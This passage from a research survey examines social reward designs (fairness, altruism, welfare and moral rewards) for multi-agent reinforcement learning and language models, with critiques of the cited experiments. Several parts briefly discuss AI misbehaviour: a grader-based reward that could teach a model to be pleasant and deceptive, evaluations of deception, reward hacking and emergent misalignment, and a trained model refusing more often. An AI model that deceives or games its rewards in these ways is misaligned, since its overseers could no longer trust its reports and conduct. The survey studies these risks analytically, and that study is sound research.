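For two agents that start by choosing at random, $q$ is one half and the condition becomes $\beta > 0.6+\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, as Fehr and Schmidt proposed for people, the condition cannot hold, and training pushes both agents towards defection. The penalty for being behind lowers an agent's reward for cooperating with a defector, and the agent cannot punish the defector in a one-round game.

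With an altruism term, the reward is the agent's own payoff plus $w$ times the partner's. When $w=0$, the reward is the agent's own payoff alone, and when $w=1$, it is the sum of the two payoffs.

| Partner's move | Reward for cooperating | Reward for defecting | Cooperating is better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects | $5w$ | $1+w$ | $w > 1/4$ |
| Cooperates | $3+3w$ | $5$ | $w > 2/3$ |

It takes less altruism to cooperate with a defector than with a cooperator. Compared with defecting, cooperating with a defector lowers the agent's score by 1 point and raises the partner's by 4, while cooperating with a cooperator lowers the agent's score by 2 and raises the partner's by 3. An agent with $w$ between 1/4 and 2/3 therefore cooperates with defectors and defects against cooperators. Two such agents can end up with one always exploiting the other, even though they have the same reward function.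 An agent with $w$ above 2/3 cooperates whatever its partner does, which is why greedy partners could exploit the agents trained on summed reward.

An altruism term with weight $w$ cannot make an agent both cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, because the first requires $w$ above 2/3 and the second requires $w$ below 1/4. A fairness term with $\beta$ above 0.4 produces both behaviors. But it gives two agents who are already defecting no reason to stop, whereas a large enough altruism term gives them one.

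### Inequity aversion in games played over time

In longer games, players receive their payoffs at different moments, so comparing them step by step would produce spurious inequalities. Hughes and colleagues gave each player a running total that fades with time:

$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$$

The product $\gamma\lambda$ is below 1, so recent payoffs count more in the running totals. An agent's reward at each step was its payoff at that step minus the two Fehr-Schmidt penalties, which were computed from the running totals instead of the payoffs. Every agent could see everyone's running total.

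The penalty recurs at each step while a gap lasts, so a small weight can have a large effect. The best results came with $\alpha=5$ and $\beta=0.05$. If the running total keeps 97.5 per cent of its value from one step to the next, an apple worth 1 point that puts an agent ahead of everyone leads to penalties totalling up to 0.05 × 40 = 2 points over the following steps. The threshold of 0.4 from the one-round game therefore does not apply here.

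Hughes and colleagues tested the reward in two grid-world games that later researchers have often used. Five agents move around, each seeing only the area near it, and earn 1 point per apple. Any agent can fire a beam, which subtracts 1 point from its own score and 50 from the target's.

Cleanup is a public goods problem. Apples grow only if the agents keep a nearby aquifer free of waste, but cleaning earns no reward and takes an agent away from the apples, so each agent does best if the others clean. Harvest requires restraint, because apples grow back faster when other apples remain nearby. An apple regrows with probability 0.05 if three or more apples are close by, with probability 0.005 if there is only one, and never if there are none. Agents that pick every apple they can therefore destroy the supply.

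Agents trained on their own payoffs did badly in both games. In Cleanup, the penalty for being ahead solved the problem, and in groups of five, two agents came to do most of the cleaning. The penalty for being behind did not help. In Harvest, the penalty for being ahead helped only a little, while the penalty for being behind helped much more, even when only one of the five agents had it.

Hughes and colleagues attribute this to what an agent can do to reduce its penalty. In Cleanup, an agent that is ahead can close the gap by cleaning, which grows apples for the others, and it soon learns this by trial and error. In Harvest, an agent that is ahead can leave apples alone, but the effect on the gap depends on how the apples are arranged, so the signal is noisy. An agent that is behind in Harvest can close the gap at once by fining those ahead. The fines reached agents while they were overharvesting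 and taught them to hold back. But the fines also wasted much of what the group gained, and Hughes and colleagues describe the resulting cooperation as grossly inefficient.

The penalty also stopped helping in both games when the experimenters delayed it. Overharvesting brings an immediate reward but does its damage much later, which makes the connection hard to learn. A penalty for inequality imposes part of the later loss at the time of overharvesting.

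The penalty for being ahead worked in Cleanup only if most of the group had it. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that agents with this penalty are quite exploitable. This seems at odds with the prisoner's dilemma calculation, where a fairness term protects the agent. The results probably differ because a clean aquifer benefits everybody, so an agent cannot clean it without also helping free-riders.

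Penalizing inequality can also lead to levelling down. In a two-player test in the same study, agents penalized for being behind pressed a button that removed the richer player's apples, although they gained nothing by it. Agents penalized for being ahead pressed a button that gave away their own apples. Both actions reduced inequality, but only giving apples away made anyone better off.

### Social value orientation

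Psychologists use the term social value orientation for a person's preferences about dividing resources between themselves and others. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) lists some of the types. Competitive people maximise the difference between their own outcome and other people's, prosocial people maximise the collective outcome, and altruistic people maximise what others get.

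McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea into a reward by describing each division as an angle:

$$\theta = \arctan\!\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right) \qquad\qquad U_i = r_i - k\,\lvert\theta^{\text{target}}-\theta\rvert$$

Here $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average payoff of the other agents, and $k$ sets the strength of the penalty for missing the target angle. In the prisoner's dilemma, exploiting a cooperator gives an angle of 0° and being exploited gives 90°. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both give 45°, because the angle depends only on the ratio of the payoffs, which are equal in both cases.

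A 45° target is usually called "prosocial", but the formula rewards equality and ignores the size of the total. An agent with this target should defect against a defector, because that restores the 45° angle. A 90° target behaves like an altruism term, and with a large enough $k$ it makes cooperation the better reply to either move.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents in Cleanup and HarvestPatch, with five agents playing at a time. HarvestPatch is a version of Harvest where the apples grow in separate patches and an emptied patch never recovers. The table gives the average total payoff for each kind of population, with its equality score in brackets.

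| Target angles in the population | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| All 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| All 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |
| Mixed, averaging 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |

In Cleanup, the 45° populations earned almost nothing, as one might expect from a reward that treats equal poverty and equal wealth alike. The altruistic populations earned much more, but a small minority of agents collected most of it. Even if every agent tries to leave the apples to others, some agents have to eat them. Most agents learned to support the group and a few learned to collect apples, although all had the same reward function.

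Mixed populations largely avoided this split. In the two populations that McKee and colleagues examined closely, agents with higher targets cleaned more and were more likely to leave the last apple in a patch. The median agent also earned more reward in mixed populations than in uniform ones (27.8 vs. 15.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 vs. 4.2 in Cleanup).

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the 45° agents. McKee and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty by testing altruistic populations and used the same value for all the others. A different value might have helped the 45° populations, since Hughes and colleagues had already shown that agents with a penalty for being ahead can solve Cleanup.

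### Total, worst-off and Nash welfare

A designer can also reward every agent for the whole group's welfare. The simplest measure of welfare is the sum of the agents' payoffs. Others are the payoff of the worst-off agent and Nash welfare, which is the product of all the payoffs. These measures can favor different divisions of a resource when dividing it more evenly wastes some of it.

| Division | Total | Worst-off | Nash welfare |
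|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 1 | **13** | 1 | 12 |
| 8 and 3 | 11 | 3 | **24** |
| 4 and 4 | 8 | **4** | 16 |

Each measure is highest for a different division. The worst-off payoff does not reflect what the better-off agent loses, whereas Nash welfare, the product of the payoffs, depends on proportional changes to both. Moving from payoffs of 8 and 3 to 4 and 4 raises the worst-off payoff from 3 to 4 but lowers Nash welfare from 24 to 16, because one payoff halves while the other rises by only a third.

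The total and the worst-off payoff only make sense if a point means the same for both agents. If the second agent's payoffs were ten times as large, at 10, 30 and 40, the total would be highest for the last division and the worst-off payoff would be highest for the first. Nash welfare would still be highest for the middle one, but it depends on where zero is set. If 10 points were added to every payoff, the first division would have the largest product, at 22 × 11 = 242, compared with 18 × 13 = 234 for the middle one.

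In the prisoner's dilemma, the product of the two players' payoffs is 9 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 when one player exploits the other. An agent rewarded with this product cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors, like an agent with a fairness term. It needs little trust to start cooperating, since cooperation has the higher expected reward once the partner cooperates more than 10 per cent of the time. But the protection against defectors depends on the exploited player's payoff being zero. If every payoff were 1 point higher, cooperating with a defector would give 1 × 6 = 6 and defecting would give 2 × 2 = 4, so the agent would let itself be exploited.

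*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* puts altruism and fairness into one formula that covers all three measures. For two agents it reads

$$u = \left(a\,r_{\text{self}}^{\,\rho} + (1-a)\,r_{\text{other}}^{\,\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

The weight $a$ sets how selfish the agent is, and $\rho$ sets how much it dislikes inequality. At $\rho=1$ the formula is a weighted sum of the payoffs. As $\rho$ approaches 0 it becomes a weighted product, and as $\rho$ falls towards minus infinity it approaches the payoff of the worst-off agent. The formula uses future payoffs, summed over the rest of the game, whereas Hughes and colleagues used past ones.

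The paper appeared online in July 2026, but the manuscript has a 2022 conference header, so the experiments are probably several years old. Two agents played a hard version of Cleanup in which half of all attempts to clean failed. The combined reward used $a=0.3$ and $\rho=0.2$, values found by a search on the game itself. The equality score in this table uses a variant of the formula that does reach 0 when one agent takes everything.

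| Reward | Points per step, both agents | Equality | Runs in which both agents cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness combined | 0.31 | 0.77 | 9 of 10 |
| Average payoff of the group | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0 of 10 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.60 | 2 of 10 |
| Own payoff | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0 of 10 |

Agents rewarded for the group's average did almost as much cleaning in total as agents with the combined reward, but one agent did all of it while the other ate, and the pair earned about 40 per cent less. When cleaning was reliable, both agents cleaned in only 6 of 10 runs under the combined reward, so part of that reward's advantage comes from the handicap of unreliable cleaning. The combined reward also did better in Harvest, at 0.72 points per step against 0.58 for the group average, but each method had only one training run there.

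When the two settings were varied separately in Cleanup, lowering $a$, which means more altruism, increased the amount of cleaning, although payoffs became very unequal when $a$ was extremely low. Lowering $\rho$, the fairness setting, didn't change the amount of cleaning but spread both the work and the payoffs more evenly.

With these settings, the formula gives 3 for mutual cooperation in the 5-3-1-0 game, 1 for mutual defection, 0.84 for being exploited and about 0.01 for exploiting. An agent would reciprocate, but against a defector it would gain only 0.16 by defecting rather than cooperating. As with Nash welfare, that margin depends on the sucker's payoff being exactly zero. The trained agents also tended not to punish free-riders. They trained only alongside agents with the same reward, so the experiments don't show how they would fare against an unfamiliar greedy agent.

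### Unequal agents and hidden payoffs

A gap in payoffs is good evidence of greed only when the agents have the same opportunities. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two prisoners, one of whom has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If both cooperate, the prisoner with the record serves 6 years and the other serves 1. If the prisoner with the record defects while the other cooperates, they serve 5 and 3 years respectively, so defecting narrows the gap.

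Defecting saves that prisoner a year and also narrows the gap from five years to two. With a penalty of $\alpha$ for each year behind, the gain from defecting grows from 1 to $1+3\alpha$. The fairness term therefore encourages the defection it was supposed to prevent, and a larger $\alpha$ strengthens that incentive.

Demir and colleagues found similar effects in training. In their version of Harvest, five agents earned 1.5 points per apple and five earned 0.5, and any agent could use a beam to remove another from play for 25 steps. Under inequity aversion, the low earners received such heavy penalties for being behind that they stopped moving, and the high earners took the remaining apples. Under social value orientation with a target of 45°, the low earners aimed their beams specifically at the high earners, which reduced the gap in payoffs.

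Their remedy compares each agent with its own past before comparing it with others:

$$\tilde e_i^t = \frac{e_i^t - e_i^{\min}}{e_i^{\max}-e_i^{\min}}$$

$e_i^{\min}$ and $e_i^{\max}$ are the lowest and highest running totals the agent has had so far. A score of 1 means the agent is doing as well as it ever has, whether it earns 0.5 or 1.5 points per apple. Demir and colleagues also gave a larger social weight to agents with more influence over the environment, and let agents learn about distant players through the ones they could see.

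With these changes, the low earners in Harvest no longer singled out the high earners, and both types harvested more sustainably. In Coins, the game from the LOLA experiments, a high earner and a low earner both learned to collect only their own colour, whereas ordinary inequity aversion had produced partial cooperation. But the designer has to set the extra weights by hand for each environment, and the experiments changed several things at once.

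The correction also involves a judgement about fairness. Once each agent is measured against its own range, a low earner doing well within that range counts as fairly treated, even if it receives a third as much per apple as a high earner. This is reasonable for detecting defection. But someone who thinks the unequal rates are unfair would want the low earners to get more apples, and the corrected reward gives no incentive for that.

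Like Advantage Alignment, all these rewards require other agents' payoffs during training, which are rarely available outside a simulation. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) had each agent learn a model of its own reward and apply it to what it saw others do and experience, to estimate what it would have earned in their place. The agents then used these estimates in reward terms for altruism, fairness and social value orientation.

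Mohamed and colleagues report that in all three games, the best of these agents achieved higher total payoffs and Nash welfare than agents trained on their own payoffs. In Cleanup with inequity aversion, the estimates worked better than the true payoffs, and the worst-off agent earned more than twice as much. In Harvest, access to the true payoffs gave the highest total, but nearly all the extra production went to one agent.

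More generally, they found that the settings with the highest total payoff often left one agent with almost nothing, so they chose among settings by Nash welfare as well as total payoff. A researcher who tunes a fairness reward only for total payoff may select an unfair group. The method is most accurate when all agents value the same things. When they do not, an agent estimates how much it would have liked the outcome itself, so it may give a partner something that it values but the partner does not want.

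### Rewards found by evolution

In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) used an evolutionary search to choose the social reward. Each agent's reward was its own payoff plus the output of a tiny neural network that took every player's payoffs as input. The agents learned to play through ordinary reinforcement learning. Over a longer timescale, an evolutionary algorithm copied and mutated the reward networks that led to the best results.

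When each agent had its own reward network and the algorithm favoured networks whose agent earned the most, groups in Cleanup still earned about nothing and groups in Harvest improved only moderately. When all five players shared a network and the algorithm scored it by the group's total payoff, they did about as well as agents with hand-designed inequity aversion. Separate networks also succeeded if the experimenters matched cooperative agents with one another, but matching agents without reward networks did not help.

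Selection for individual payoff undid altruistic rewards, much as training on individual payoff undoes cooperation. An agent with an altruistic reward helped the others in its group, whose reward networks then spread in place of its own. The shared network removed this competition because no player in a game could have a more selfish reward than the rest.

Different networks evolved in the two games. In Cleanup, the network only had to make other agents' payoffs rewarding, which amounts to an altruism term. In Harvest, the network developed two large weights of opposite sign, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a more complicated preference that keeps others from overharvesting. This agrees with the earlier finding that the two games require different forms of inequity aversion, and suggests that a social reward tuned on one kind of dilemma may do poorly on another.

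Networks that used recent payoffs generally did better than networks that used expected future payoffs, which are useless until the agents have learned to predict them. But Mohamed and colleagues found that inequity aversion worked best when it included an estimate of future payoffs, because an agent that has just cleaned the river seems badly off judging by its past payoffs, even though apples will soon grow for it.

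### How people judged the agents

Agents trained with these rewards may eventually interact with people, who can refuse to do so. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, had 501 people play Coins for money with agents trained on a target angle of either 0° or 45°. In training, pairs of 0° agents took coins of both colours and finished with a total near zero, while 45° agents learned to leave their partner's coins alone. The experimenters also made a clumsy version of each agent by replacing half of its moves with random ones.

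In the first two experiments, 200 participants met all four agents. They rated the 45° agents as much warmer than the 0° agents and preferred to play with them. They also preferred the clumsy selfish agent to the other selfish one. In a statistical model of their preferences, higher warmth ratings predicted a stronger preference for an agent and higher competence ratings predicted a slightly weaker one, which McKee and colleagues had not expected.

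The other 301 participants played one round with a single agent and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. Their choice affected their earnings, so it is stronger evidence than a stated preference. Perceived warmth raised the odds of staying with the agent (odds ratio 2.1), while perceived competence had no detectable effect. The two ratings together predicted the choice better than the participant's score did. A designer who judged these agents only by points would therefore have missed much of what made people want to keep them as partners.

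In written comments, several participants said they felt guilty about taking coins from the 45° agents, and one deliberately took fewer because the agent had been "too nice". McKee and colleagues contrast this with other research that found people keen to exploit benevolent AI. Another participant, however, admitted to stealing the agent's coins because it was easy, and felt bad about it afterwards.

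## Rewarding language models for moral and considerate conduct

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested whether prompting is enough to make language models act morally in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games. The models often failed to do so even when the prompt gave an explicit moral context, particularly when the moral choice lowered their own payoff. Instead of relying on prompts, several groups have put moral principles into the reward.

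### A moral rule and a total payoff as rewards

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, took their principles from two traditions in moral philosophy. Deontological ethics judges an action by whether it follows a rule, and their rule was not to defect against a cooperator. Utilitarianism judges an action by its consequences for everyone, so their utilitarian reward was the total payoff of both players, the same as the summed reward in earlier experiments. The rule became a penalty:

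$$r_t = \begin{cases} -3 & \text{if the agent defects in round } t \text{ and its partner cooperated in round } t-1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

They compared these two rewards with the agent's own payoff, and with a combination of its own payoff and the penalty.

The training game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which defecting against a cooperator earned 4 points instead of 5. With that change, cooperating earns the agent 1 point less than defecting and gives its partner 3 points more, whichever move the partner makes. The table shows which move earns more in the current round under each reward, and by how much.

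| Reward | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | Defect, by 1 | Defect, by 1 |
| Total payoff | Cooperate, by 2 | Cooperate, by 2 |
| Penalty alone | Cooperate, by 3 | No difference |
| Own payoff with the penalty | Cooperate, by 2 | Defect, by 1 |

Rewarding total payoff favours cooperating with everyone, which leaves the agent open to exploitation. The penalty alone doesn't determine how the agent should treat a defector. Always cooperating and playing tit-for-tat both get a perfect score of 0, so the agent's response to defection depends on the model's earlier behaviour and on side effects of training. If the reward also includes the agent's own payoff, the agent does best in each round by copying its partner's previous move, which is tit-for-tat. In theory, this combination protects the agent from exploitation better than the other two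 moral rewards.

Tennant and colleagues trained Gemma2-2b-it, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, for 1,000 episodes with PPO. In the prompt, they gave the model the payoffs and the result of the previous round, labeled the moves "action1" and "action2", and told it to reply with a move and no explanation. They penalized any other output. The model's partner was either a tit-for-tat program or another language model that was also learning.

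The model learned strategies that matched the moral rewards, even though it was prompted for the action that would achieve "the highest possible score in points". A reward can therefore override the apparent aim of a prompt, and a designer whose prompt conflicts with the reward may be training the model to disregard part of its instructions.

### Unlearning a selfish strategy

Tennant and colleagues also trained models first on the models' own payoff and then on a moral reward. They used "unlearning" to mean a change in a model's priorities, without any removal of knowledge. Switching rewards moved the models only partly away from selfish play.

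The update rule suggests one reason why. In the one-parameter example from the prisoner's dilemma, the average update is $\alpha\,p(1-p)\,g$, where $p$ is the probability of cooperating and $g$ is how much more cooperating earns than defecting. If selfish training has brought $p$ down to 0.01, and $g$ is 2, as it is when the reward is total payoff, the average update is only about $0.02\alpha$ because the model rarely cooperates and so has little cooperation to reinforce. PPO differs in its details, but it also learns only from moves the model tries.

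Imitation avoids this problem because, in supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies the cooperative answer and raises its probability directly. The update is $\alpha(1-p)$, or $0.99\alpha$ in the same situation, which is about 50 times larger than the update from rewards. A developer whose model is thoroughly selfish might therefore start with demonstrations and switch to rewards once the model cooperates often enough.

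### Imitating a moral agent

Lu, Chen and Hansen (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, used imitation alone. They took utility functions from economics, calculated which choices would maximise them, and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on those choices. Their game was a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which one player moves after seeing what the other did. One set of examples came from a purely self-interested agent, and the other from *homo moralis*, an agent that also asks what would happen if everyone acted as it does. In the standard form of this utility function,

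$$u(x,y) = (1-\kappa)\,\pi(x,y) + \kappa\,\pi(x,x),$$

$\pi(x,y)$ is the agent's payoff when it plays $x$ and its partner plays $y$. The weight $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent cares about the payoff it would get if its partner made the same choice.

The one-round 5-3-1-0 game shows how this differs from altruism or a dislike of inequality. If the partner cooperates with probability $q$, the agent does better by cooperating when

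$$\kappa > \frac{1+q}{3+q}.$$

The threshold is 1/3 against a partner certain to defect and 1/2 against one certain to cooperate. An agent with $\kappa$ = 0.4 therefore cooperates with defectors and exploits cooperators, the same odd pattern that a moderate altruism term produces. The formula does not include the partner's welfare. The agent cooperates because it would get 3 points if everyone cooperated and 1 if everyone defected.

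Lu, Chen and Hansen had to know the right answer to every example before training, whereas reward training requires only a way to score the model's answers. This advantage is small in a game with two moves, since anyone who can compute the reward can usually compute the best move. It matters much more in open conversation, where no one can specify a single best reply but a grader can often tell a good reply from a bad one. A model trained with rewards also learns from the situations its own moves lead to, such as a partner's retaliation, which a fixed set of examples may never include.

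An and Du (2025), in *MoralReason*, chose to train with rewards because earlier research they cite found that reinforcement learning generalised better than supervised fine-tuning. But they did not train a model with supervised fine-tuning alone on the same moral choices, so their results cannot show how much the reward added.

### Transfer between games

A model that cooperates in its training game may have learned a moral rule, or only which label to type when it sees a certain kind of table. To find out, Tennant and colleagues tested their trained models on four other two-player games with different payoffs, and some of the moral strategies carried over. But the new games also offered two actions and presented their payoffs in a similar way. An and Du object that this similarity, together with the large number of training steps, makes it hard to prove that the model generalised.

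As precautions, Tennant and colleagues avoided the words "cooperate" and "defect" and repeated their baseline training with the two labels reversed. Reversing the labels made little difference to learning overall, which rules out a problem with their order during training, but each model may still have learned to favour whichever label meant cooperation in its own training run.

Changing the prompt after training is a better test. Tennant and colleagues tried swapping the action labels, reversing the payoff matrix and leaving out the payoffs, and the trained behaviour broke down or became more random.

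Some of these failures are more damaging than others. The rule against exploiting cooperators concerns the effects of a move, so a model that had learned it should still follow it when the labels change or the table is rearranged. Without payoffs in the prompt, however, the model cannot tell which action is cooperative, so choosing at random is reasonable. The tests suggest that the model learned something tied to how the training prompts presented the game. A 2-billion-parameter model answering in a single word may also be unlikely to learn more than that.

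### Rewarding moral reasoning

An and Du tried to teach models the reasoning behind a moral choice as well as the choice itself. They took 680 two-option moral dilemmas from the MoralChoice dataset, selecting ones on which human annotators had disagreed. In one, a soldier must decide whether to kill a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then reasoned through each dilemma as a utilitarian, as a deontologist and as a virtue ethicist, who asks what kind of person one should be. An and Du treated Claude's choices as the correct answers, so the reward measured agreement with Claude's version of each theory.

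They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B-Base for each theory, using GRPO with four attempts at each dilemma. An attempt scored 3 points for choosing the correct option, −1 for the other and −3 if the choice was unclear. Its reasoning could add up to 2 more points, at 0.3 for each word it used from a list associated with the theory.

An and Du capped the keyword reward at 2 so that vocabulary could never outweigh the choice. This works when the attempts choose differently, but GRPO compares attempts only with each other. If all four choose correctly and use 4, 4, 5 and 5 of the listed words, their rewards are 4.2, 4.2, 4.5 and 4.5, and their advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. They would get the same advantages if two had chosen correctly and two had not. Once the model reliably picks the right option, the training signal comes entirely from vocabulary. The main experiments include no run without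 the keyword reward, so it is unclear whether that reward improved the reasoning or just the wording.

For the final experiments, An and Du kept the 171 dilemmas on which the three theories did not all agree. They trained on 119 and tested on 50 others. The test score for a theory $f$ was

$$\tilde s^f = \frac{\exp(s^f/\tau)}{\sum_{f'}\exp(s^{f'}/\tau)},$$

where $s^f$ is the share of choices that agree with the theory and $\tau$ is a constant called the temperature.

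| Theory rewarded | Score before training | Best score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Deontological | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | 0.586 |

The scoring formula exaggerates differences between theories when the temperature is low, so a score of 0.964 does not mean that the model gave the utilitarian answer 96 per cent of the time. At a temperature of 0.1, for example, a model would also score 0.964 if it agreed with the utilitarian answers 80 per cent of the time, with virtue ethics 42 per cent and with deontology 38 per cent. An and Du also picked the best score on the test dilemmas over the course of training, which inflates the results. The utilitarian model peaked at the last step, but the deontological one peaked halfway through and then declined.

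Training for virtue ethics brought no improvement. An and Du think this is because the base model already leaned toward virtue ethics. The keyword reward may have contributed, since a model that often chooses the right option from the start would get much of its training signal from which words it used.

An and Du's objection to Tennant and colleagues also applies to their own study, because its test dilemmas have the same two-option format as its training dilemmas. Models could also have taken a shortcut by favouring the first option, which was the deontological answer in 74.7 per cent of the dilemmas, the virtue ethics answer in 71.5 per cent and the utilitarian answer in 58.5 per cent. If these figures cover all 680 dilemmas, the differences must come from the 171 on which the theories disagree. In those, the deontological answer comes first about 64 percentage points more often than the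 utilitarian one, and the virtue ethics answer about 52 points more often.

A model that always chose the second option would therefore look strongly utilitarian. At a temperature of 0.1, it would score about 0.99 on the 171 dilemmas regardless of their content. Unless An and Du shuffled the options, their most impressive result could largely reflect the order of the options. This explanation fits the deontological result less well, because a model that always chose the first option should agree with virtue ethics more than with utilitarianism, but the trained model agreed more with utilitarianism.

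### Scoring each turn of a conversation

Most dealings between people involve more talk than a choice between two options. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, trained models in Sotopia, a simulated environment where two characters with private goals persuade, negotiate with or accommodate each other. At the end of a conversation, a language model grades each character on seven dimensions:

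- achieving its goal
- being believable
- gaining knowledge
- maintaining the relationship
- keeping secrets
- following social rules
- gaining money or other material benefits

One grade for a whole conversation is a noisy signal of how good each remark was, because a good remark may occur in a negotiation that fails. Yu, Qi and colleagues had GPT-4o read the finished conversation and estimate, from 0 to 1, how much each turn contributed to the result. A turn's score on a dimension is the conversation's final grade on that dimension multiplied by this estimate. A turn with a contribution of 0.8 gets 7.2 if the final grade was 9, and 2.4 if it was 3.

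They then rescaled the scores on each dimension to run from 0 to 1 and combined them in a weighted average. If the rescaling uses the highest and lowest scores within a single conversation, the final grade cancels out, and the best turn of a disastrous negotiation scores as highly as the best turn of a successful one. Rescaling across many conversations would avoid this.

These scores rely on hindsight, which isn't available during a conversation. Yu, Qi and colleagues therefore trained a reward model to predict the scores from the conversation so far and used its predictions as the reward in GRPO. The trained agents scored 7.17 for achieving their goals on a set of hard scenarios and 8.31 on the full set, higher than every other method in the comparison.

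The result is good evidence that detailed social feedback makes a model more effective in conversation, at least as judged by another language model. It is weak evidence about fairness, because the main measure is how well an agent achieved its own private goal, and none of the seven dimensions measures how evenly the characters divided anything. Relationship maintenance was one of the two most useful additional dimensions, but Yu, Qi and colleagues valued it because it helped agents achieve their goals. They also point out that a misleading claim can help a negotiator get a better outcome. A grader asked which turns contributed to success could score that claim highly, and the reward would then teach the model to be pleasant and deceptive.

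### OpenAI's training on beneficial traits

The largest experiment of this kind comes from OpenAI. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction, concern for human welfare and fairness. They used a language model to write realistic conversations in which showing a trait was difficult, and paired each conversation with criteria for a good response. The full set covered 15 traits and 12 domains, including health, law, business, and games and negotiations.

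These conversations made up only 5 per cent of the reinforcement learning data, and the rest was OpenAI's usual mixture. A comparison model received the same amount of training on the usual mixture alone. On new conversations of the same kind, the model trained with these conversations had an average trait score of 0.607, compared with 0.406 for the comparison model.

The fairness score rose from 0.532 to 0.764. Jagadeesh and colleagues define fairness as applying standards that would still look fair if the parties' identities or affiliations were swapped, so the score measures equal treatment rather than even division.

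The effects extended well beyond the training conversations. The trained model did better than the comparison model on 44 of 53 other evaluations, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It improved by a statistically significant amount on 30 evaluations and declined by a significant amount on 3. A version trained only on health conversations improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, including ones for deception and cheating on programming tasks.

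A learned answer format is much less likely to explain these gains than the matrix-game results, because these evaluations differ from the training data in subject, format and grading method. As a control, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. That model showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved significantly on seven. The conversations alone were therefore not enough to produce the gains.

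Part of the change was greater caution. The trained model refused 23.9 per cent of requests in the alignment evaluations and 2.7 per cent of everyday requests, compared with 13.2 and 1.5 per cent for the comparison model. But refusals do not explain the gain in fairness. When Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only cases where neither model refused, the fairness score still rose from 0.549 to 0.777.

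Of the 53 evaluations, none that the paper names is a dedicated test of fairness or cooperation between parties. Most concern deception, reward hacking, safety or health. The closest is Machiavelli, which uses text-adventure games to measure whether a model will do harm to score points. MoReBench, a test of moral reasoning, appears in a separate analysis of how scores vary across OpenAI's models. The paper gives no complete list, so an unnamed evaluation could be relevant, but the figure of 44 out of 53 is not evidence that the model would share more or cooperate more reliably. Having the two models play the ultimatum game and the repeated prisoner's dilemma would be an inexpensive way to test this.

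Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning the model to give bad medical advice would undo the improvements. In other research, this kind of fine-tuning has made models misbehave in unrelated areas too. The table shows how far the scores fell, compared with a model that had received no reinforcement learning.

| Evaluation | Fall without reinforcement learning | Fall after beneficial-trait training |
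|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's behaviour specification | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The trained model learned to give bad medical advice, but the damage spread much less to other areas. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison cannot show why. Any long period of reinforcement learning might make a model harder to change, whatever behavior it rewards, and they did not repeat this test on the comparison model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

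The test with harmful prompts did include the comparison model, so it is better evidence that the traits themselves matter. A prompt telling the models to give poor medical guidance lowered the comparison model's average score on five health and mental health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144. The model trained on beneficial traits fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. Both models responded about equally to a prompt that encouraged careful guidance, so the training had not simply made the model ignore prompts. Neither the fine-tuning test nor the prompt test measured the fairness trait, so it is not known how well the improvement in fairness would hold up.

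## The size and scale of rewards

A designer has to choose how large to make a reward as well as what it counts. Tennant and colleagues took 3 points from a model that betrayed a cooperator, but they could have taken 0.3 points or 300. Whether the size matters depends on the training algorithm and on whether the designer scales the whole reward or only one part of it.

### The scale invariance theorem

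In theory, multiplying every reward by the same positive number $c$ doesn't change which action is best. *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (2023), a paper on training agents from demonstrations, proves this using the Q function, which gives the total reward an agent can expect if it takes a certain action now and follows its policy afterwards. Multiplying every reward by $c$ also multiplies every Q value by $c$, so the same action still has the highest Q value.

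For example, multiplying the prisoner's dilemma payoffs by 10 gives 50, 30, 10 and 0. Defecting still earns more in a single round. Cooperating against tit-for-tat is still better whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 2/3, because the immediate gain from defecting and the later loss both grow tenfold.

The proof also covers adding a constant to every reward, provided the agent cannot change how long the game lasts. If it can, an extra point per round gives it a reason to prolong the game.

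The theorem is about the best possible policy, which training may never reach. Training stops after a limited number of updates, and designers often penalize a model for moving too far from its starting policy. In both cases, the size of the reward can affect the result.

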